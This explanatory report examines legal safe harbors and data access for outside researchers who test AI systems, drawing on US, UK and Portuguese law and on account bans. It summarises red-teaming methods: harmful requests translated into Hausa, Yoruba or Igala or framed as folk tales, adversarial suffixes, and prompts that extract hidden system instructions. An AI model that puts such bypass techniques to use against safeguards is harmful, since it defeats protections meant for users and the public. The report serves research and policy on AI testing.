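# Legal safe harbors and data access for outside researchers testing AI systems

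## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what companies control

An outside researcher is anyone who tests an AI system without being employed or contracted by its maker. Outside researchers include academics, journalists, artists and hobbyists. The systems they test have very large audiences. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). In 2023, its chatbot ChatGPT had a little over 100 million weekly users, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024).

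Companies run most AI systems on computers they control and set the rules for using the systems. These rules often forbid tests that would expose a fault, and the company usually holds the only records that would show how often users encounter it. One remedy is a legal safe harbor, a promise or law that protects researchers from legal action for good-faith research (testing that aims to find or fix faults and takes care to avoid harm) if they follow set rules. The other is rules on data access, most of them European, that require companies to open some of their records or models to researchers.

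### A test in Hausa

Tens of millions of people in northern Nigeria and the Sahel speak Hausa. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models give sound medical advice in it. Its twelve questions, each written in English and Hausa, cover malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. Nigerian guidelines require six months, and stopping early is a main cause of drug resistance. Two Hausa speakers scored every answer from 2 (correct) to −1 (actively harmful).

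Five small models that a clinic could run on its own hardware averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The sixth was a frontier model, one of the most capable then available, which the team used over the internet through Google's Gemini service. It scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and the scorers judged none of its answers harmful. They first judged 5% of the small models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers harmful. The Hausa figure fell to 25% after the team settled 22 disagreements between the scorers, using a rule it wrote after seeing those disagreements. The study covers only 128 answers, and neither scorer had clinical training. The gap between the small models and the frontier model is the more reliable result, because the second scorer also found it without seeing the first scorer's marks.

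Other studies have measured whether models refuse harmful requests in such languages. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fourteen requests per language, such as how to prepare a poison. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English and between 35% and 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The method may explain some of that drop. The English requests were blunt, while the others were framed as folklore or historical drama, and the software that counted refusals looked for English phrases such as "I can't". However, larger studies also found lower refusal rates. Across three models and 23 languages, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that refusals fell from 87.9% in widely used languages to 43.9% in languages with little training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) traces research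 on the problem back to Yong, Menghini and Bach, who translated unsafe English prompts into such languages in 2023. The translated prompts got past a leading model's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 1% for the English originals.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly as any condition or behavior that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. A confident wrong answer about malaria is a flaw, even though no attacker is involved. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, the kind security professionals handle. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws, as Faruna did. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. Some researchers, including Faruna, reserve the word for deliberate tricks such as role-play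 or scrambled syntax. Faruna denies that the West African requests were jailbreaks because a native speaker might naturally phrase them that way. Companies define jailbreaks differently, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat the test.

### From account to publication

A researcher who opens an account to put the Hausa questions to ChatGPT must accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). Terms of service like these are a contract between a company and an account holder. OpenAI's terms incorporate its usage policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses, so breaking the policy also breaks the contract. OpenAI may suspend or delete the account for breaking either one.

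OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as weapons development and terrorism. The list defines neither phrase. A separate passage on training rival models allows "model evaluation and benchmarking". A researcher who asks an ordinary question, such as how to treat malaria, to see whether the answer is dangerous could plausibly be doing either permitted evaluation or forbidden safety testing.

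Faruna's requests would more clearly break company rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models forbids users to bypass guardrails "by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" without prior authorization, and gives jailbreaking as one example. Under that wording, a plain request for a poison recipe in Igala probably counts as a bypass, whatever researchers call it. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five companies' terms prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails, and the team concluded that they would prohibit research into how easily guardrails fail. The team also had trouble working out which of Google's several documents applied to Gemini.

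A researcher comparing a model's answers in English and Hausa would get more reliable results from a script that sends every question twenty times and stores the replies than from typing by hand, but OpenAI's terms for individual users forbid extracting output automatically. Software can send requests to a model through an interface called the API, which OpenAI offers under a separate business contract. Either way, the company decides which model answers. OpenAI promises individual users 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm them, and advance notice if it shuts down a service. Those terms don't require notice of model updates, so the researcher could unknowingly put the English questions to one version and the Hausa questions to the next.

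Filters add a second uncertainty, because companies surround a model with software that screens its inputs and outputs. If ChatGPT declines to answer a question about a feverish child, the cause may be a filter on the question, the model's training, or the chat window cutting off the reply. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside, as Longpre and colleagues point out, and each would need a different fix. Technical failures also leave gaps in test results. Several requests that Oladimeji and colleagues sent to the Gemini service returned errors, so the frontier model's scores are based on fewer answers.

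The company keeps a log of the conversation. OpenAI reserves the right to use people's prompts and the responses they receive to enforce its rules. Anthropic also monitors use, and if it suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit or end their access. Banned users are not allowed to return through another account. A researcher who sends dozens of requests for poisons risks these penalties because the test looks much like the misuse it imitates in the log.

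The logs also contain the information researchers most need to judge how serious a flaw is. Davidson and colleagues quote OpenAI's count that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, which the company based on its own analysis of conversations. Nobody outside the company can repeat that count, or find out how many of the questions were in Hausa and how ChatGPT answered them.

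Publication is the only step that doesn't require the company's approval, provided the researcher has signed nothing beyond the ordinary terms. But the company's control over the earlier steps still affects what the paper can contain. Developers told Longpre and colleagues during the *FLARE-AI* project that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, the version, the route of access (website, API or another firm's product) and the user's location. Claude alone comes in several families, versions and modes. A researcher can report only those details that the company discloses.

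### Four kinds of tester

How much this control limits testers depends on their relation to the company, and it limits employees least. They can read the logs and examine the model and its filters directly, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems. Outsiders, however, have had to take these teams' results largely on trust. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), criticizes developers for advertising the safety of their models based on internal red teaming without releasing evaluations that others could reproduce.

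Companies invite contractors to test models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving these testers early versions of a model, in some cases with the safety measures removed, and giving several organizations the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the findings. The testers sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI must review and approve what they publish. One contract excerpt treats the outputs of an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. The testing organizations METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after such a review.

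Some researchers fall between the invited and the uninvited, gaining access through a program in which the company chooses whom to admit. Anthropic runs one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, in which approved applicants work with adjusted safeguards. OpenAI may grant "specific partners" case-by-case exceptions to its usage policy, valid only for the approved use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and that applicants without connections might hear nothing back. That evidence dates from early 2024 and comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had a stake in the matter.

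Other outside researchers test without asking permission. They open an ordinary account, test the public product and publish what they find. Longpre and colleagues cite the 2023 work on low-resource languages as one example of outside red teaming that revealed flaws after release. They also give a reason to expect more such findings, which is that a company's own safety team may be too small, and too similar in background, to represent everyone who uses its products. For example, few people can write a natural-sounding request in Igala, a language with about two million speakers, and a company has no particular reason to employ one of them.

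### Why uninvited testers depend on the company

The leading AI models require accounts and show each output to one user at a time, so researchers have no public record of what a model has told other people. Longpre and colleagues argue that this gives AI developers more control over who studies them than earlier technology companies had. Someone looking for bugs in installed software can keep a copy and examine it offline for months. Social media researchers have less access, but they can at least read public posts as other users see them, and anyone can use a search engine without an account. An AI company that dislikes a line of research can close the researcher's account without going to court, and the researcher then loses every other project that ran on it.

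Models with downloadable weights are the exception. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds, and anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can run the model themselves. All five small models in the Hausa study were of this type. The team ran them itself, so no company could watch the conversations or change the version partway through. It used a free program, Ollama, on settings that make a model give the same answer to the same question each time, so that others could repeat the test exactly.

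Access to weights also lets researchers study a model's internal activity, which they cannot see through a chat window. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* measured the activity inside three models as they processed harmful and harmless requests. A pattern that marks requests as harmful in widely used languages was also present in neglected ones, but it was weaker, so fewer harmful requests reached the level at which a model refuses. This suggests a fairly easy repair, which is to adjust the threshold using a few dozen examples from the language in question. Someone who saw only the replies could not have told whether the models had failed to detect the harm or had detected it too weakly to refuse.

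Testing downloadable models cannot replace testing closed ones. In the Hausa study, the two gave opposite results, and a team that had tested only the five small downloadable models might have concluded that language models in general are unsafe in Hausa. Conversely, Oladimeji and colleagues warn that a good result from a frontier model gives no assurance about the small models that clinics with poor internet connections would use. Researchers who want to know how a product with a billion users behaves have to test that product, on terms its maker sets.

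### Protection and access

Uninvited researchers therefore need two separate things. The first is protection from reprisal, such as a lawsuit or a closed account. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter demanding this protection, and Stanford HAI reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered it comprehensively. The second is access to information that the company holds, such as its logs, a model's version history, how its filters work or, at the deepest level, the model's weights.

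Outside researchers need both legal protection and access to data, because neither provides the other. If OpenAI promised never to sue or suspend good-faith researchers, they could ask the Hausa questions without risk, but nobody outside the company would learn how many Hausa speakers had received a dangerous answer. A researcher with a lawful copy of a company's health conversations could count the dangerous answers already given, but could still lose an account for asking the model another question.

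## Which laws an uninvited tester may break

Suppose a researcher in the United States repeats Faruna's test on ChatGPT. The researcher opens a paid account, frames a request for a poison recipe as a Hausa folk tale, and has a script send 200 variants. The model answers some of them. OpenAI closes the account partway through, so the researcher opens another to finish. The researcher never steals a password or sees another user's data, and publishes the refusal rates without the recipes. OpenAI could object to this test under contract law, a computer-crime statute and a copyright statute, but its chances of success would differ greatly among the three.

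### Breach of contract

The contract claim is the easiest to prove. The prompts break OpenAI's rule against circumventing safeguards, and the script breaks its rule against extracting output automatically. Breach of contract is not a crime, but OpenAI could close the account, as it did here, or sue for damages or a court order to stop the testing.

Damages would probably be small, because US courts award them only for losses that the breach caused, and 200 prompts cost a company very little to answer. A critical paper could cost it far more, but the social media company X failed to recover that kind of loss. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts in breach of the platform's terms and published reports on hate speech there. X sought compensation for lost advertising that it put at tens of millions of dollars. Judge Charles Breyer of the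 federal district court in San Francisco dismissed the case in March 2024, reasoning that advertisers had left because of what the center published and that X was trying to punish the center for its speech. X appealed.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It contains close to a dozen grounds of liability and no exemption for research, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). The most relevant ground makes it an offense to obtain information by deliberately entering a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". A first offense is usually a misdemeanor, but it can be a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000. A company can also bring a civil suit if the intrusion cost it at least $5,000 within a year, including what it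 spent on investigating.

People access a computer without authorization when they have no permission to use it at all. They exceed authorized access when they may use the computer but obtain information from a part of it that is closed to them. For years, some prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a written rule about how to use a computer was also a violation.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had searched a license-plate database in return for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to look up license plates and his reason for doing so did not matter. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down for a given person, but it did not decide whether a contract can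 close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* planned a study much like an AI test. They wanted to create fictitious accounts on job sites, which the sites' terms prohibited, to see whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. In 2020, trial judge John Bates ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA, and he dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had a prosecution to fear. His reasoning helps AI testers, but other courts don't have to follow it.

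*hiQ v. LinkedIn* helps uninvited testers less than its reputation suggests. hiQ, a data company, copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was probably not access without authorization, because anyone could read the profiles without an account. ChatGPT's answers to other people are not public like those profiles. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

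Together these rulings make it unlikely that the researcher committed a federal crime with the first account merely because the prompts broke OpenAI's terms. The second account is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company acted without authorization when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop, even though users had given it permission to use their accounts. A researcher who returns after a ban has received a similar message from the computer's owner.

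### Whether a jailbreak counts as hacking

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) argues that a researcher with a valid account still gains access without authorization by using a folk tale to get a recipe that the model didn't give in response to a blunt request. On this view, software controls which content a user may receive, and anyone who knowingly gets around it has passed a closed gate in the sense of *Van Buren*. Kilovaty compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, which the law already treats as hacking. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field to make the database release restricted records. Kilovaty adds that the same rule should apply whether the information was stored in advance or generated on the spot, and that the wording of a prompt can prove intent. In one example, a model refused to write a post encouraging drunk driving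 until researchers added a string of letters and symbols designed to defeat its safeguards.

Kilovaty acknowledges a serious objection. The legal scholar Orin Kerr distinguishes a real barrier from a mere speed bump, and it is hard to say which a model's refusal is. The refusal rates from the last section suggest a speed bump, since a request that fails in English may succeed in Yoruba without any trick. The comparison with SQL injection is also weaker than it looks, because SQL injection makes a database execute data as a command, whereas a chatbot is meant to respond to whatever a user types. *Ignore Prior Instructions* finds a related gap in the law when an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent later reads. The attacker bypasses no barrier, because the agent already had permission to read the material.

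Kilovaty's argument is stronger when a prompt extracts something the company has hidden, such as the standing instructions it adds to each conversation. OpenEvidence (2025), a medical AI company, made that claim in court when it accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, of "dozens of 'prompt injection' attacks", which it described as a type of cyberattack. Pathway allegedly posed as a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get into a service reserved for medical use, then wrote prompts to make the AI reveal how it worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) disputed the claims over the CFAA, terms of use and circumvention. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports that Pathway also accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts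 on Pathway's platform under false pretenses to benchmark it.

The court never decided who was right, because OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence kept the right to bring the claims again and planned to pursue them against Doximity. A third suit, against Veracity Health, settled days later. All three defendants were business rivals accused of stealing trade secrets, so even a victory for OpenEvidence would not have established the legal position of an academic who publishes refusal rates, although the CFAA's wording on access does not distinguish between rivals and academics.

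OpenAI also called prompting a "hack" in its dispute with the *New York Times*. The newspaper sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on millions of *Times* articles without permission, and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing articles nearly word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the *Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those examples, had exploited a bug, and had used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. The *Times* replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

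In a motion to dismiss parts of the newspaper's case, OpenAI accused the *Times* of hacking but did not ask the court to hold it liable for hacking or breach of contract. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. He did not rule that the newspaper's prompting was a computer crime, so the episode set no precedent against testers. It does show that a company may describe ordinary prompting as hacking when the results embarrass it, though the *Times* had lawyers to answer the charge.

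### Circumvention under copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 mainly to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. Circumventing means descrambling or decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing or disabling the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. The measure must "effectively" control access, meaning that a person normally needs to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment to get in.

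An AI system contains software that copyright may protect, so a company could argue that its filters control access to that software and that a jailbreak circumvents them. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of loss. If each of the researcher's 200 prompts counted as an act, the total could reach $500,000.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, can exempt certain activities from section 1201. An exemption for good-faith security research already exists. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another to cover tests for bias and other harmful outputs, since those tests might not count as security research. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records their case. Supporters included HackerOne, which runs bug bounties; the Hacking Policy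 Council, an advocacy group; and a group of academics led by Kevin Klyman. They described closed accounts, limits on how fast a user can send prompts, and safeguards that block inputs. They also argued that the research copied little and would make AI systems more valuable by correcting their flaws.

The opponents included trade groups for software and the creative industries, as well as the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They thought the proposal was far too broad, because manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, and an exemption for research on any AI system could open those devices to piracy. They also pointed out that the researchers had not identified a digital lock they needed to break. The opponents argued that the obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to suspend.

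The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, supported one for AI, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, nevertheless recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. Perlmutter accepted that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright. The request failed because section 1201 did not appear to forbid the research in the first place. Perlmutter reached that view by considering each obstacle that the researchers had described:

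- **Accounts.** A login system is a genuine access control, and breaking into one could violate section 1201. But most district courts have held that a person who enters valid credentials has not circumvented anything, even if the owner did not authorize the use. Opening a new account after a ban therefore falls outside the section.
- **Rate limits.** These require users to wait, which is different from requiring them to supply information. A script that pauses for longer after each error stays within the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write one. Switching between internet addresses also did not appear to be circumvention, although the evidence on that was thin.
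- **Safeguards.** Filters, hidden instructions and safety training do not require a user to apply anything to gain access, since a nearly infinite variety of prompts passes through them. The system also processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt. One study in the record found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody attacked them.

On this reading, the researcher's whole test would be lawful under section 1201, including the use of the second account, which looked risky under the CFAA. Perlmutter thought one kind of jailbreak, adding seemingly random text that defeats a model's training, came closer to traditional circumvention, but doubted that even this qualified.

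The evidence of harm to research also suggested that the obstacle was account suspensions rather than copyright law. One group of researchers left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment because repeated jailbreak attempts got their accounts suspended. They did not say that section 1201 had deterred them. The image generator Midjourney twice banned an author who was testing whether it reproduced copyrighted images, but the author opened two more accounts and finished the project. An exemption would not have required either company to keep an account open. Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said that the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

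Members of the Hacking Policy Council's team were fairly pleased with the Copyright Office's decision. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that researchers threatened under section 1201 can now cite the Office's reasoning in their defense. This protects them less than an exemption would, because a court may read the statute differently. The reasoning also covers only the techniques in the record, so a researcher who broke encryption to study bias could still be liable.

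Two later rulings suggest what courts may treat as circumvention. In December 2025 Judge Stein considered a complaint by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had ignored robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away. He ruled that ignoring it was not circumvention, as Sookman reports in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a case over SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep automated tools out of its search results. Reddit alleged that SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity had bypassed SearchGuard to extract Reddit content. The court allowed most of the section 1201 claims to go forward but has not yet decided whether they are right. A tester who disguises a script to get past a system that detects automation now has more reason for concern than one who types a clever prompt.

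The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents by February 22, 2027, and anyone replying by March 22, 2027. The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have contested. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030.

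### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department borrowed that exemption's definition of research for its policy on when federal prosecutors should bring CFAA charges. Under the policy, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was, and was meant to be, "good-faith security research". To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and the work must be designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The person must also use the findings mainly to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

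The department also announced that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for federal charges. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* lists the department's examples, including exaggerating on a dating profile and creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites. The researchers in *Sandvig* had planned something close to the second example.

This policy makes a federal prosecution for the poison-recipe test unlikely, but OpenAI could still sue under the CFAA because the policy only instructs federal prosecutors and does not change the statute. State prosecutors may also apply their own computer-crime laws, such as California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. A defendant cannot enforce the policy in court, and a later administration could withdraw it.

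Because the policy focuses on security, it may not cover research into other kinds of harm. A prosecutor might accept a jailbreak that releases a poison recipe as security research, because it defeats a safeguard. Making an image generator produce sexist caricatures also defeats a safeguard, but the resulting harm has little to do with security. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Without further guidance, the company wrote terms under which AI developers can promise not to sue.

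### Statutory defenses in Britain and Portugal

Written law gives testers less protection in the United Kingdom. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer with intent to access any program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The offense requires no damage and carries up to two years in prison, and the Act has no defense for research.

British courts have also read "unauthorized" more broadly than the US Supreme Court did in *Van Buren*. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that an American Express employee's access was unauthorized when she opened customer accounts that weren't assigned to her, even though the company's system let her open them. A company could try to extend that reasoning to prompts that its usage policy forbids. Security companies have campaigned for years for a statutory defense. In December 2025 the security minister,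 Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards.

Portugal adopted such a defense that same month, when it put the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive into national law. A new article in its cybercrime law exempts people from punishment for access that would otherwise be criminal, if they meet strict conditions. They must be looking only for vulnerabilities that they did not create, and may earn nothing beyond their normal professional pay. They must immediately report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center. They must do no more than is necessary, and may not use phishing, malware, password theft or attacks that overload a service. Once the vulnerability is fixed, they have ten days to delete any data they obtained.

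The Portuguese defense doesn't depend on the owner's consent, which is what an uninvited tester most needs, but it fits AI testing imperfectly. A researcher can easily report a faulty login page and delete the data once the company fixes it, but a model's tendency to answer questions about poison when asked in Hausa may never be fully fixed, and a court might not consider it a vulnerability at all. The exemption also covers only criminal punishment, so the researcher is still bound by any contract with the company.

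### American bills on AI

US lawmakers have written many bills on AI since 2025, but the main ones regulate developers and don't change the legal position of outside testers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states, four of which had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates a new offense for researchers, and none contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an AI model. California's law protects whistleblowers, but only certain employees of the developer qualify.

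Disclose.io's review mainly concerned people who use AI to test other systems. It warns that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks would also give AI developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system in question. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and notes that developers refused such requests before the bills existed. It recommends Connecticut's wording as a model because the state defines a cyberattack as access without or beyond authorization, which excludes authorized tests. That definition would not help the researcher in the ChatGPT example, who had no authorization beyond an ordinary account.

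Neither of two related federal bills from 2025 would protect uninvited testers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors who report dangers at AI companies, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit advanced models to a government testing program. An older proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, includes a safe harbor for research, but only on social media platforms. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, concluded that it probably excludes services such as OpenAI's API and asked Congress to extend it. They had also supported the copyright exemption, but warned that it would not be enough while researchers could still be liable under the CFAA.

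### Outputs that are illegal to create

The legal risks discussed so far come from how a researcher obtains an output. Some outputs are themselves illegal, especially sexual images of children. People have used image generators to make such images, so it is important for safety to know whether a particular model will produce them. But a researcher who tests this directly will have made an illegal image if the model produces one.

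US federal law forbids knowingly producing, receiving or possessing child sexual abuse imagery. The definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and images altered to show an identifiable child. A separate law covers obscene drawings and other images of fictional children. Neither statute has an exception for research. A person charged with possession has a narrow defense if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This might help someone who came across an image by accident, but it is little use to a tester who asked for one, because it does not apply to production and a reliable test needs far more than two outputs.

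The Constitution protects some virtual child sexual imagery, but researchers cannot safely plan a study around that protection. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on such imagery that was neither obscene nor made using a real child. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images in his home, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material there. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand, and the government appealed the dismissal. The 2025 ruling concerns only images of children who do not exist, and a tester cannot know beforehand whether a model will produce the likeness of a real child.

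An AI company can give up its own right to sue researchers over its contract or its computers, but it cannot protect them from prosecution for an offense against the public, because only the government can decide whether to prosecute. The company's employees are subject to the same law. Longpre and colleagues note that company safe harbors in general protect researchers from civil but not criminal liability. They recommend that governments issue clear guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, create safe harbors of their own.

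English law makes it a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including a computer-generated one that looks like a photograph. A legitimate reason is a defense to possessing such an image but not to making one, so even a child-protection charity could not lawfully test whether an AI model can produce one. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organizations as authorized testers. These organizations include the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and has them removed. Authorized testers may check whether a model can produce indecent images of children, extreme pornography, or intimate images of people who have not consented. The foundation recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period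 of 2024.

The scheme gives outside researchers no general right, so an academic or journalist without a designation remains subject to ordinary criminal law, however careful the work. In either country, they can study related questions without creating an illegal image, such as whether a text filter rejects a request when the image generator is switched off, though usually only the company can arrange such a test. Anyone who comes across illegal output by accident has to report it without saving or forwarding a copy, so some forms for reporting flaws include special instructions for this material.

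## Evidence that bans and legal threats deter research

People who argue for protecting outside researchers assume that some hold back because they fear a lawsuit or a closed account. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which the fear of punishment stops people from doing something legitimate, even if nobody would have punished them. Longpre and colleagues also count unclear norms as a cause, since researchers who cannot tell what a company allows may drop a project to be safe.

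Abandoned studies produce no papers or court files, so nobody can count them directly. The team that left the chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment after losing accounts is a rare visible example, and is visible only because it published the rest of its work. Even when researchers say they gave up a project, fear may be only one of several reasons.

### Closed accounts

The best-documented case involves Reid Southen, a concept artist whose film work includes *The Hunger Games*. In December 2023, Southen found that a new version of the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills, including one from *Joker*. DailyAI's *Midjourney V6 criticized for being too good at copying* (2023) reports that Southen's main concern was companies training AI on artists' work without their consent. According to Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who later published the findings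 with Southen, Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped the account's history the same day.

Longpre and colleagues report that Midjourney then suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, which soon cost Southen hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to keep banned users from returning. It also changed its terms to threaten such research with suspension or legal action. It warned users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen persisted and became a co-author of *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, but a tester with less money or determination might have stopped at the first ban.

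Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, another chatbot company. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so others can't check how careful the work was or why the companies acted. Those details matter because people disagree about what counts as research. In May 2023 Midjourney banned a user who had made realistic images of politicians cheating on their wives, for a series on how AI would "revolutionize the blackmail industry". The user presented the series as a warning, but Futurism was relieved that the company was acting against misinformation before an election.

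Public cases like Southen's are harder to find in 2025 and 2026, but companies have kept their powers to punish users and in some cases extended them. In December 2025 Reddit closed a forum where over 229,000 members exchanged jailbreaks for ChatGPT, while X was changing its rules to make jailbreaking punishable, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). People join such forums for many reasons, so the closure is weak evidence of harm to research. Midjourney may still ban any account without notice or refund, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary Account Suspension and Ban*.

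Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. These totals suggest that mistaken bans are numerous, but they don't separate researchers from spammers and criminals, so they can't show how many tests the bans interrupted.

### What testers report

Longpre and colleagues grouped what they heard from one another and from fellow researchers into six themes, three of which describe a chilling effect:

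- **Research.** Some researchers delay or narrow a safety study for fear of a ban. Many wait to see what happens to the first people who try something, then stay within the same limits.
- **Disclosure.** Researchers who are unsure of the rules may publish late, or share a sensitive finding only with close contacts.
- **Choice of problem.** Researchers may prefer a mild attack on a text model to one that produces offensive images, even if the images would do more harm.

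The fourth theme is the advantage of knowing someone at the company. The fifth is the lack of agreed norms, for example on whether to warn a company before publishing. The last is the choice between testing downloadable models and closed ones.

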